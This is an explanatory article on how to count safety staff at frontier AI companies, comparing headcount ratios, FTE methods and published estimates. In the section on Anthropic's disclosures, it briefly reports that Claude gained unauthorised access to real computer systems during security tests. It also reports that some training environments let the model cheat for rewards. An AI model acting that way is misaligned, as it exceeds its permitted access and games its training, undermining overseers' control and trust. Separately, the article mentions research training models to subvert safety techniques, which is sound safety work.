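# Counting safety staff at AI companies: the safety-to-capabilities headcount ratio as a campaign metric

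## What a safety staffing ratio measures

A safety staffing ratio compares the number of people at an AI company who work on reducing AI risks with either its whole workforce or the number who work on making its models more capable. Campaigners, journalists and former employees mostly apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of these companies say that safety is central to their work, and critics use headcounts to check whether the companies' hiring matches that claim. One outside tally in 2026 counted 373 people, and some campaigns have based demands on such figures.

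Safety staff work mainly on reducing the risks of AI systems. Capabilities staff work mainly on making models more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Many employees belong to neither group. OpenAI at one point advertised 817 vacancies, a large share of them in sales, data-centre construction, finance and marketing.

### What the two groups do

Capabilities staff build and train the models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* advertises work on the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* describes a group that hopes to build an AI scientist and was, at the time, trying to make models better at using computers. Making training smoother and cheaper also counts as capabilities work. The tasks in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* include making the computing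 cluster more reliable for big jobs and raising its throughput.

Safety work is more varied. Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. One project in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well it does. A technique that the model gets past easily is weak. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a trained model is carrying out, much as one might reverse-engineer a program without its source code. A sample task from Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* is to build a pipeline that collects petabytes of activations, the numbers a network produces internally as it processes text, for researchers to study.

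Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI's job posting for *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* is for someone to build and keep refining such tests for risks the company has identified. Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users from abusing a capable model. OpenAI's posting for *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* is for someone to design components that prevent, monitor and detect cyber misuse, and to build them into the company's products without slowing those products too much.

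The remaining roles look more like jobs at any large internet company, and OpenAI's list of vacancies has examples of each. A security engineer for insider threats looks for people inside the company who misuse their access. A trust and safety analyst handles user safety cases as they come in on weekends. A policy manager for national security works on the rules for how a model should respond to requests that touch on the subject.

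A narrow count includes only alignment, interpretability and similar technical safety research. A broad count adds evaluation, misuse safeguards, security, trust and safety, and policy. The companies do not organise their teams along these lines. Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which any narrow count would include, also works on defences against adversarial attacks and on pre-release model assessments. Anthropic's interpretability team has a joint project with the pre-training team. An engineer on that project may be doing safety research, capabilities research or both, but whoever compiles the headcount has to assign each person to a single category.

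Counting staff by department also misses many safety jobs. OpenAI lists about fifteen vacancies in Safety Systems and Alignment, the two departments where a narrow count would naturally start. It lists many more safety jobs in other departments, including a product manager for safety measurement in Product Management, an engineer for API safety in the team that builds the API (the interface through which other firms' software calls the models), and an editor for safety transparency in Marketing. *Data Scientist, Preparedness* is a post on the team that tracks catastrophic risks, which belongs to Safety Systems, but the post is listed under Data Science. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, who leads attempts to elicit dangerous biological information from the company's systems, belongs to Intelligence and Investigations.

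Searching for the word "safety" brings its own errors. OpenAI's list includes a lead safety engineer for robotics, whose job is presumably to prevent physical injuries, and its Trust & Safety department was recruiting support specialists for advertising. The company was also hiring for RSI in its Research department while Safety Systems sought a researcher in "Recursive Self-Improvement Safety". If RSI has its usual meaning of recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), then jobs with nearly the same name belong on opposite sides of the ratio.

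### Research roles and implementation roles

Who gets counted also depends on a division within safety work. MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 about the people they needed. It found that frontier developers treat technical safety research and production implementation as distinct roles. Researchers explore and test new ideas, while implementation staff build those ideas into a working product. Implementation staff must reduce harmful outputs without damaging the model's coding, factual accuracy or ability to follow instructions.

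AI companies fill safety research and implementation jobs differently. According to MATS Research, they draw heavily on their existing engineers for implementation, because the work needs senior software skills and knowledge of the company's own systems. Outsiders have a better chance at research posts. So when a company wants more safeguards in its product, it may well move an engineer from another team. Total headcount stays the same, and there may be no public advert or new arrival. The engineer probably hasn't published safety research either. A count based on public evidence will therefore tend to include research roles and miss implementation roles, and the size of the undercount will vary with how each company staffs its product teams.

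This evidence is fairly weak, because MATS Research describes its study as a synthesis of interview impressions and gives no figures for how many people hold each kind of job. MATS Research wanted to learn how to prepare candidates for hiring, not to measure companies. Still, the difference it describes is visible in the adverts. OpenAI's cybersecurity post has "Researcher" in its title and sits in Safety Systems, but much of the work is fitting safeguards into products alongside product engineers. The post would count as research by title but could reasonably count as implementation by task.

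### Two formulas and the choices behind them

Two quantities go by the name of a safety staffing ratio:

safety share = safety staff ÷ a stated total

safety-to-capabilities ratio = safety staff ÷ capabilities staff

If a company hires a thousand salespeople and changes nothing else, safety staff become a smaller share of all employees, but the safety-to-capabilities ratio doesn't change. The ratio is therefore a better guide to the balance of technical effort. However, calculating it requires identifying both safety and capabilities staff. Calculating the share requires identifying only safety staff and finding the total headcount, which is often easier to get than a count of capabilities staff. The two measures are interchangeable only when the stated total consists entirely of safety and capabilities staff. A ratio of r then corresponds to a share of r ÷ (1 + r), so a ratio of 1 to 9 is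 equivalent to a share of 10%.

The choice of total makes a large difference. The number of all employees is the easiest to find but the least informative about research. Counting only researchers is the most informative option, but companies differ on who counts as one, which makes this total the hardest to pin down. Technical staff falls in between, but job titles complicate the count. In 2025, Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, said that all research and engineering hires share one title, "Member of Technical Staff". The 2026 version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, no longer has that sentence, but still says that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. "Member of Technical Staff" is also a common title at OpenAI, as PYMNTS reported in *Workday CTO Leaves for Anthropic as AI Tools Pressure Enterprise Software*.

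The Next Web's *Workday's CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role* reports that in 2026 Peter Bailis, chief technology officer of the business software company Workday, left to join Anthropic as a member of technical staff. His role was in engineering for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A colleague working on interpretability could have the same title, so searching a professional network for it would reveal very little about which technical employees work on safety.

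Statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades in counting the people who do research and development. The standard guide, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, recommends classifying people by the tasks they perform, and not by job position, qualifications or seniority alone. Someone with a researcher's contract who does a technician's work on a project counts as a technician. The same rule would suit safety staff, but applying it would require information about daily work that outsiders rarely have.

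The manual is also useful on part-time effort. A headcount treats a person as in or out. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one FTE. Applied to safety work, the OECD's definition becomes:

safety FTE = hours spent on safety work in a period ÷ hours in a normal full-time load for that period

No one can count as more than one FTE in a year. The OECD asks for both measures because counting only people whose primary function is research understates the effort, while counting everyone who does any research overstates it. It recommends checking whether people who spend less than a tenth of their time on research, about 20 working days a year, contribute enough to include. Safety work by people in product or training teams is hard to count for the same reason. A model trainer who spends every Friday on safety tests counts as zero safety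 staff by main job, one by the loosest headcount, and 0.2 by FTE.

The ratio also depends on who counts as part of the company. The OECD's totals for research personnel include outside contributors as well as employees, but Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, warns that some national headcounts leave external personnel out, which makes them harder to compare. AI companies also have contractors, and some have fellows. Anthropic, for example, gives its fellows funding and mentorship. The OECD counts doctoral students if they receive pay or a grant for their research, so by analogy, funded fellows who do safety research probably belong in a count of safety staff. If they are included there, they also need to be added to the company total, or the safety share will be too high.

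The count also needs a rule for support staff. The OECD includes an accountant who works only for one research team but excludes the general accounting department, even if that department handles the team's budget. By that rule, a programme manager who works solely on AI safeguards would count as safety staff, but a recruiter who fills all kinds of research jobs would not.

### One invented firm, four figures

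A made-up example shows the effect of these choices. Suppose a firm has 5,000 employees, including 600 researchers. Sixty of the researchers do alignment work and the other 540 do capabilities work. Another 240 employees, none of them researchers, work on evaluation, safeguards, security and policy. The firm can truthfully report any of the following.

| What the invented firm counts | Calculation | Reported figure |
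|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers among all employees | 60 ÷ 5,000 | 1.2% |
| All safety staff, broadly defined, among all employees | 300 ÷ 5,000 | 6% |
| Alignment researchers among all researchers | 60 ÷ 600 | 10% |
| Alignment researchers against capabilities researchers | 60 ÷ 540 | 1 to 9 |

The highest percentage is more than eight times the lowest, though both describe the same workforce. A critic would quote the 1.2% and the firm's press office the 10%, and both would be accurate. Dividing the 300 broadly defined safety staff by the 600 researchers gives a flattering but meaningless 50%, since 240 of the 300 are not among the 600. Comparing those 300 people with the 540 capabilities researchers does give a legitimate ratio, 5 to 9. It is five times the ratio in the table, entirely because the definition of safety staff is broader.

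Part-time work also changes the figures. If 100 of the 540 capabilities researchers spend one day a week on safety, and the 60 alignment researchers do nothing else, the safety share of researchers by main job is still 10%. Counting everyone who does any safety work raises it to 160 of 600, or about 27%. In FTEs it is 80 of 600, a little over 13%, which comes closest to the work actually done. If the firm also takes on 30 fellows to do alignment research, the main-job share becomes 90 of 630, or about 14%.

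Two companies that both report 10% safety staff may be staffed very differently. The percentage is hardly usable until the reader knows who counts as safety staff, who is included in the total, whether the unit is people or working time, and whether both figures include outside workers.

### What a campaign needs from a metric

A well-defined number can still be useless for putting pressure on a company. Outsiders must be able to obtain the figure, because otherwise the campaign depends on the goodwill of the company it is criticising. The campaign must also be able to compare companies, which requires a shared definition. The figure should change when a company's conduct changes, but not when the company only reorganises its staff. It should also be hard to fake, so that the easiest way for a company to improve it is to do more safety work. These requirements conflict. Safety FTEs by task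 would track conduct most closely, but only the company could supply them. Anyone with internet access can count job titles, but titles at these companies often do not reveal who works on safety.

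## Counts made from outside the companies

The fullest recent count of safety staff at AI companies comes from Parmy Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column of 18 March. It reported that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate after the companies declined to give her their own figures.

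Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reprinted the column, which briefly describes the method. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work involved safety. It counted those who align AI tools with human values, keep the tools secure, or prevent them from triggering psychosis in users. The count is broad, although the column doesn't specify whether it includes policy staff. The 11,000 is also an estimate.

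The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 safety staff, and it includes that figure because Anthropic disputed it. Subtracting 119 from the four-company total leaves 254 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together. Glass.ai does not appear to have published the split between those three or any note on its method. Even for Anthropic, it is hard to calculate safety staff as a share of all staff from the column alone, because it doesn't give the company's total headcount, though Anthropic's share-sale filing does.

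### What the crawl adds and what it misses

Olson wanted to give the companies the benefit of the doubt, so Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety staff. It included participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws in a company's products. Most of these participants are outsiders, so they fit badly into a count of people who work full time on safety. Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts, and it is unclear from the column whether the 11,000 includes them.

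Vague job titles could make the figure too high or too low. Glass.ai included some people with the catch-all title "member of technical staff", so it must have used other evidence to identify those who work on safety, perhaps their online profiles or papers they co-wrote. A loose rule would count capabilities engineers who once helped with a safety test, while a strict one would miss alignment researchers who write nothing about themselves online.

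Other errors push the count down. A crawler can't find people who have no public profile, and people in security may have good reason to keep theirs bare. Companies also move engineers into safety work from other teams, which MATS Research found to be a common way of filling implementation jobs. An engineer who changes teams inside OpenAI may not update LinkedIn for months, if ever. (The same lag inflates the count when a safety researcher moves to capabilities work or quits.) A count of Google DeepMind's safety staff may also miss people who protect its models from misuse but work for other parts of Google and list Google as their employer.

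Researchers measuring the whole AI workforce face the same problem. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that counts by occupation or by skills can include too many loosely related jobs. They also miss cutting-edge technical roles that don't fit the existing categories. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

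For the Glass.ai figure, the misses probably outweigh the false inclusions. A safety employee has to leave some public trace to enter the count at all, and Olson herself says that the analysis likely misses relevant staff at each firm. How much this matters is a matter of arithmetic. Let *c* be the fraction of the real safety staff whom the crawl found, and *p* the fraction of the 373 who really are safety staff at these companies. Then:

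estimated safety share = (373 × *p*) ÷ (*c* × 11,000)

| Fraction of real safety staff found (*c*) | Share if all 373 belong in the count (*p* = 1) | Share if a fifth do not (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Three quarters | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Half | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| One third | 10.2% | 8.1% |

Nobody outside the companies knows *c*. Glass.ai could estimate it roughly by checking how many of the people who wrote each company's recent safety papers appear in its crawl. Published authors are easier to find than most staff, so the result would be a best case.

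Olson's main point holds even if the count is far off. If Glass.ai found only one safety employee in three, safety staff would still be about a tenth of the workforce. The count is too imprecise for finer claims, such as comparisons between companies. A company measured at 3.4% could easily have a larger share of safety staff than one measured at 5%, if its safety staff were less visible online. The share also depends on who is included in the total. If half of the 11,000 work in sales, finance and other non-technical jobs, and all 373 safety employees are technical, then safety staff are 6.8% of technical employees, even if the crawl missed no one.

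### What the companies said about the figures

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low but again declined to supply better ones. xAI did not answer her emails. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and a Google DeepMind spokeswoman said an extensive team across the company contributed to it, but neither statement included anything an outsider could check.

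Anthropic's reply was more specific. According to the text in Mint, the company said that safety was part of the work of every important team, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people have reducing AI risks as their day job. The first objection concerns definition, since a count by main job leaves out part-time safety work. The second concerns coverage, since Anthropic is saying that the crawl missed many people who should be counted by Glass.ai's own standard. The company could settle the coverage question by publishing a single number, though it might not want rivals to know how it divides its staff.

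Olson takes the need to crawl LinkedIn as a sign that safety may not be the priority the companies claim. Their refusal to publish safety headcounts is weak evidence for that because, as her column also points out, AI companies are secretive about how they develop their models and what data they train on. Still, a company with an impressive figure would have some reason to publish it, and none of the three companies that said the published estimate was too low released its own figure.

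The count of 373 may also well be out of date. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of 1 October, gives LinkedIn data showing that vacancies related to AI safety rose 91% in twelve months. Some of those vacancies were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the data covers vacancies rather than hires, and LinkedIn's category is very broad, running from technical researchers to policy analysts and including employers other than the four companies.

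The total has probably changed as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the companies' job adverts and found that sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Adverts don't show whom a company employs, but if the companies fill these jobs, the safety share of all employees will tend to fall. If a new crawl in 2027 found a lower share, anyone who wanted to call it a retreat from safety would first need to rule out growth in sales staff as the cause.

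### McAleese's estimates of the whole field

Stephen McAleese tried to count everyone who works on AI safety at companies, universities, charities and government bodies. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as governance and policy. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. In the 2022 post he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes problems such as biased algorithms and self-driving cars, so his technical figures for companies are close to a narrow count.

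The 2025 table of technical organisations lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in Meta's superintelligence alignment and safety group. Together these make 90, about 15% of the field's 604 technical FTEs. A separate table of non-technical organisations lists 10 governance staff at OpenAI and 10 at DeepMind, but has no row for Anthropic or Meta. xAI appears in neither table. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50 technical FTEs, more than any company. This may be partly because the method can count most of the staff at a specialist institute but only the dedicated safety teams at a company.

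McAleese told a reader that he based each number on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and what the organisation had published and who was associated with it. He called the final figure "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the big companies he also used their research agendas, and he counted only teams that spend all their time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

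One reader was surprised by how few technical safety researchers the table gave for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, at least a third more than the table shows. McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating both companies, since they had grown quickly. He also said that many employees who sometimes work on safety could together add a lot of effort without appearing in his count, a gap that more searching would not fix.

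A reader noticed that the post's technical table listed Apart Research, a small safety organisation, twice, and McAleese removed the duplicate. His text now gives 629 technical FTEs, of whom 604 are at organisations still active in 2025. The foot of the table still shows a total of 645, although its rows add up to 629. These errors matter little because he rounds the figure to 600.

A more serious objection is that McAleese's estimates may be too low. His 2022 graph showed fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but the 2025 edition shows more than 100 for the same year. A reader pointed out that the revisions all went upwards, and suggested that McAleese may keep discovering people who had already been working on safety for years. If so, the latest figure, 604 technical FTEs in 2025, would also be too low. The reader roughly estimated that the true number was 50% to 100% higher,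 which would be 900 to 1,200.

McAleese gave two reasons for the change. The new edition covers more organisations, roughly as the reader suspected, and it uses a different model. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size, while in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its current size. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore gets 30 safety FTEs in every year since then. This inflates the early years but doesn't show whether the 2025 figure is too low, so the reader's estimate of 50% to 100% is probably too high. Someone who remembered the field in 2015 thought the estimate for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed.

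The new model also makes his growth rates hard to use. It holds every organisation at its current size, so its total grows only when someone founds a new organisation. If Anthropic had doubled its alignment team in 2024, the curve would have moved up by the same amount in every year since 2021, with no jump in 2024. He finds that technical safety FTEs have grown by 21% a year, and one reader guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40%, which would mean that safety was falling behind. Because of how the model treats size, the 21% figure can't show whether safety teams at the companies have kept pace with the rest of the staff.

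Comparing the two headline estimates avoids the problem with the model, but the longer list of organisations still affects the comparison. Some of the rise is real, because the European AI Office, which McAleese puts at 50 non-technical FTEs, did not exist in 2022. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of the rest is growth and how much is better searching.

### Counts from 2021 to 2023

People still quote outdated counts, and the figures can easily change meaning when people repeat them. Hogarth and Benaich (2021), in *State of AI Report*, an annual slide deck by two technology investors, found fewer than 100 researchers working on AI alignment at seven leading organisations, which included academic labs as well as companies. Their team did the research itself and counted only long-term alignment work, not safety research on nearer-term problems. DeepMind had the largest and most established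 team.

The deck also gives alignment researchers as a share of each organisation's headcount. Anthropic had the highest share, at 42%. That figure is a poor baseline for judging Anthropic in 2026, because when the deck was made the company was new, described its whole purpose as AI safety and research, and had few of the sales and support staff that a large business needs.

In the executive summary of the same deck, Hogarth and Benaich write that fewer than 50 researchers work full time on AI safety at the major AI labs. The number is probably lower here because it leaves out the academic groups. But they also write "safety" instead of "alignment" and omit the note about nearer-term work, so anyone who read only the summary would think the count covered more kinds of safety work than it does.

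A year later the State of AI Report (2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, and compared this with the "under 100" in its previous edition. The 2021 figure covered alignment researchers at seven organisations, some of them academic, while the 2022 figure covered safety researchers at large labs. The apparent tripling may therefore reflect both hiring and the wider label.

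*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of 29 March 2023, compares the number of alignment researchers with the number of capabilities researchers, which the other counts do not. Aschenbrenner estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. He was arguing that alignment needed billion-dollar projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers.

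Aschenbrenner took the figure of 300 from "a recent post" and thought it plausible "if we're counting generously". It matches McAleese's 2022 total for technical safety and may well come from there. The 100,000 is extrapolated from the 30,000 people who attended one machine-learning conference, ICML, in 2021. Aschenbrenner calls the 100,000 capabilities researchers in one place and everyone working on machine learning or AI in another. The wider description includes a hospital researcher who trains a model to read X-rays, who isn't directly making frontier models more capable. McAleese thought the true number of capabilities researchers was far lower, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward.

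Aschenbrenner's figures for individual companies are more useful, though he has little confidence in them. In the version of the essay on his site, For Our Posterity, he puts about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of about 400 employees. In a footnote, he guesses that DeepMind had 10 to 20 people on scalable alignment, out of more than 1,000, and that Anthropic had 20 to 30 on alignment and interpretability, out of somewhat over 100. Scalable alignment means methods that would still work on systems more capable than the people supervising them, so the OpenAI figure leaves out anyone who was making the ChatGPT of the day behave well.

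The same essay supports very different ratios. There was one alignment researcher for about every 300 machine-learning researchers worldwide, one for every 57 employees at OpenAI, and one for every four or five employees at Anthropic. Campaigners usually quote the first ratio, which is the least informative about any particular company. Aschenbrenner did not blame OpenAI for its small team, because he thought the company would gladly have hired more alignment researchers but there were few good ones to hire.

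The figure of 300 is not well established, although it appears in all three sources from 2022 and 2023. McAleese counted technical safety researchers in the entire field, Aschenbrenner took his figure from someone else's estimate, and the *State of AI Report* counted only researchers at large labs. The two original estimates can't both be right under one definition, unless almost nobody did technical safety research at universities or charities in 2022. Aschenbrenner's own guesses for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic add up to between 37 and 57 people, less than a fifth of what the *State of AI Report* had given for large labs the year before.

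### Which counts can be compared

| Source and date | Who counts as safety staff | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, with Glass.ai, March 2026 | Broad: alignment, security, user safety; includes fellows and bug bounty participants | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | 373 of more than 11,000 employees; Anthropic 119 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, technical | Narrow for companies: full-time technical safety and interpretability teams, in FTEs | 67 active organisations | 604; Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
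| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, non-technical | Governance, policy, advocacy and related research, in FTEs | 49 organisations | About 500; OpenAI 10, DeepMind 10 |
| McAleese's 2022 post | Work to reduce existential risk from AI, in FTEs | Whole field | About 300 technical and 100 non-technical |
| Aschenbrenner, March 2023 | Narrow: scalable alignment; interpretability too at Anthropic | Three companies | OpenAI about 7 of 400; DeepMind 10–20 of over 1,000; Anthropic 20–30 of over 100 |
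| Aschenbrenner, March 2023 | Technical safety researchers, from another author's estimate | Whole world | 300, against 100,000 in machine learning |
| State of AI Report, 2022 | Safety researchers | Large AI labs | About 300 |
| Hogarth and Benaich, October 2021 | Narrow: long-term alignment research only | Seven companies and academic labs | Fewer than 100; Anthropic 42% of its headcount |

Aschenbrenner's 2023 estimates and McAleese's 2025 estimates are the best pair for judging a trend at the companies, since both are narrow counts for the same three firms. OpenAI rises from about 7 to 15, Google DeepMind from 10–20 to 30, and Anthropic from 20–30 to 40. The combined total rises from 37–57 people to 85. Narrow safety teams probably grew over those two and a half years, but the size of the increase is unreliable because both men were guessing and Aschenbrenner's OpenAI figure covers a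 single team.

McAleese's figures also allow a comparison between companies at one date, because he applied the same rule to each. He put Anthropic at 40, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15. If the reader who put Google DeepMind's team above 40 was right, Anthropic no longer leads. OpenAI is far enough behind both that its rank is somewhat more certain.

The differences between Glass.ai's and McAleese's figures reflect their definitions much more than growth in safety staff. Glass.ai found 119 people at Anthropic, about three times the 40 McAleese had counted roughly six months earlier. Anthropic can't plausibly have tripled its alignment and interpretability teams in that time. Most of the gap must come from security, misuse and other work that a broad count includes, and from people McAleese missed. The gap is wider still for the other companies: Glass.ai found 254 people at OpenAI,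 Google DeepMind and xAI, while McAleese counted 45 technical FTEs at the first two, or 65 with governance staff. xAI accounts for some of that gap, but it is unclear how much because Glass.ai has not published a breakdown by company. It would therefore be wrong to cite 40 for Anthropic in 2025 and 119 in 2026 as evidence of progress, or to reverse the comparison to claim a decline.

None of the sources gives a safety-to-capabilities ratio for any individual company. Olson, Aschenbrenner, and Hogarth and Benaich all compare a company's safety staff with its entire workforce, and McAleese doesn't give company totals. The only capabilities figure is Aschenbrenner's guess of 100,000 for the whole world.

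## Numbers from the companies and the people who worked there

An AI company can count its own safety staff from its payroll and team lists. Outsiders rely on what the company announces, what securities law requires it to disclose, and what current and former employees tell journalists. The 2026 announcements mostly give the number of people who changed jobs. Anthropic's share-sale filing gives the company's total headcount, and former employees count the colleagues they knew. A campaign would instead want the number of safety staff at one company on one date, under a definition the company has published.

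### Anthropic's 150 product engineers

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described what it had changed and reported that roughly 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

In early April, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and it started a company-wide effort to strengthen them. Product teams stopped work on most new features. The transfers to this work were temporary, and each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their previous jobs. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer, so most of the 150 had probably gone back to product work well before Anthropic published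 the number on 31 August.

Even in the spring, not all of the 150 would have counted as safety staff. None moved to alignment or interpretability research, so a narrow count would leave them all out. A broad count would include those who went to security, but most definitions of safety staff exclude reliability engineers, who keep a service running, and privacy engineers, who protect customers' data. Anthropic did not say how many people went to each of the three areas.

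Working time gives a better sense of scale than headcount. If all 150 had worked full time on security from early April to the end of June, they would have contributed about 38 person-years. That is still a large effort, but it is a quarter of what 150 permanent employees would contribute in a year.

Anthropic also said researchers had rotated out of pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. These researchers matter more to a safety-to-capabilities ratio than the product engineers do, because they left jobs that make models more capable. Anthropic didn't say how many had moved, and the press mostly repeated the figure of 150.

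Some news reports left out important details about the figure. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) kept the two facts that matter most, that the transfers were temporary and that they belonged to an earlier security push. Fortune (2026) gave the April start but described all 150 engineers as moving to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) used the number to illustrate a statement that Anthropic "is reallocating resources toward model security". ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) also used the present tense, saying the company "is seconding" the engineers. Readers of the last two would expect those teams to have 150 extra people in September, when most had probably left them.

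Some of Anthropic's safety work that spring involved no transfers. The company had found that some of its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, let the model cheat, and it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and fix them. The review flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The people who did the repairs stayed in their usual teams, where a count by main job would probably class them as capabilities staff. If 60 people (an invented number) had spent the whole month on it, they would have done five person-years of safety work without changing the safety headcount.

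### The transfers of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced more transfers to safety work on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that mainly argues for new laws on frontier AI. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models for users), according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). More than 100 others were now following them, including some senior technical team leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* (2026) also puts the number at more than 100 and describes all of them as technical employees.

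Transfers like these change both halves of a safety-to-capabilities ratio. A product engineer who moves to security adds one to the safety staff and leaves the number of capabilities staff alone, if product engineers weren't in it to begin with. A pre-training researcher who makes the same move adds one to the first number and takes one from the second. When *n* people move from capabilities to safety:

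new ratio = (safety staff + *n*) ÷ (capabilities staff − *n*)

If the invented firm with 60 alignment researchers and 540 capabilities researchers moves 40 people from capabilities to alignment, its ratio goes from 1:9 to 1:5. If it instead hires 40 alignment researchers from outside, the ratio goes to 1:5.4. The resulting ratios are almost the same, but only the first change takes 40 people off capabilities work, which would matter to a campaign that wants to slow the development of more capable models.

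Nobody outside Anthropic knows how long the November transfers will last. The company postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that it is using the extra six weeks for staffing and technical changes. If 100 people worked on safety for only those six weeks, they would contribute about 12 person-years, compared with 100 if they stayed for a year, and the announcement is consistent with either.

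The 150 in the spring, the "dozens" after that and the later group of more than 100 do not add up to about 300 new safety staff. Most of the 150 had probably returned to product work by the summer. The "dozens" came largely from the same teams as the researchers who rotated out in the spring, so some people may be counted twice.

The November figures are also surprisingly large compared with the outside counts. Even if "dozens" means only two dozen, the people moving outnumber the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March and are more than three times the 40 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 table. Anthropic may have doubled its safety workforce, but more likely the outside counts were too low.

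Outsiders have no way to check the transfers, because Anthropic named neither the people nor the dates they moved. Amodei does have a reason to be careful, since Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier and shareholders can sue over materially false statements by a chief executive. He also writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, who may soon be able to check directly whether 100 people changed teams.

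Amodei's earlier claims about effort were vaguer. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. Some readers would accept 5% as substantial and others would expect 40%. It is also unclear whether the fraction refers to people, money or computing capacity, so no staff count could disprove the claim.

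Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* repeats the company's point that safety work is spread across departments. It groups the company's safety goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy, which together amount to Anthropic's own broad definition of safety work. Anthropic could report a headcount for each, with a separate line for people who divide their time.

### The headcount in Anthropic's prospectus

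Anthropic's total workforce is much better documented than its safety staff. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading by the newsletter writer thezvi, cites page 228 of the filing for a headcount of about 5,300 at 30 September.

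A second figure from the filing agrees with it. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), an article from Barron's, gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over the previous twelve months. Thezvi reports revenue of $35 billion for that period, which implies about 5,300 employees. Since both figures come from Anthropic, their agreement rules out a journalist's copying error but not a mistake by the company.

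The headcount in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, is credible because investors can sue a company, its directors and the banks that sell its shares over material errors in a registration statement. Anthropic also has little to gain from misreporting how many people it employs. The SEC does not vouch for the number, and the filing's cover carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

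The 5,300 figure includes all employees, so it can be used as the total only when calculating safety staff as a share of the whole workforce. It also applies to a single date in a period of very fast growth.

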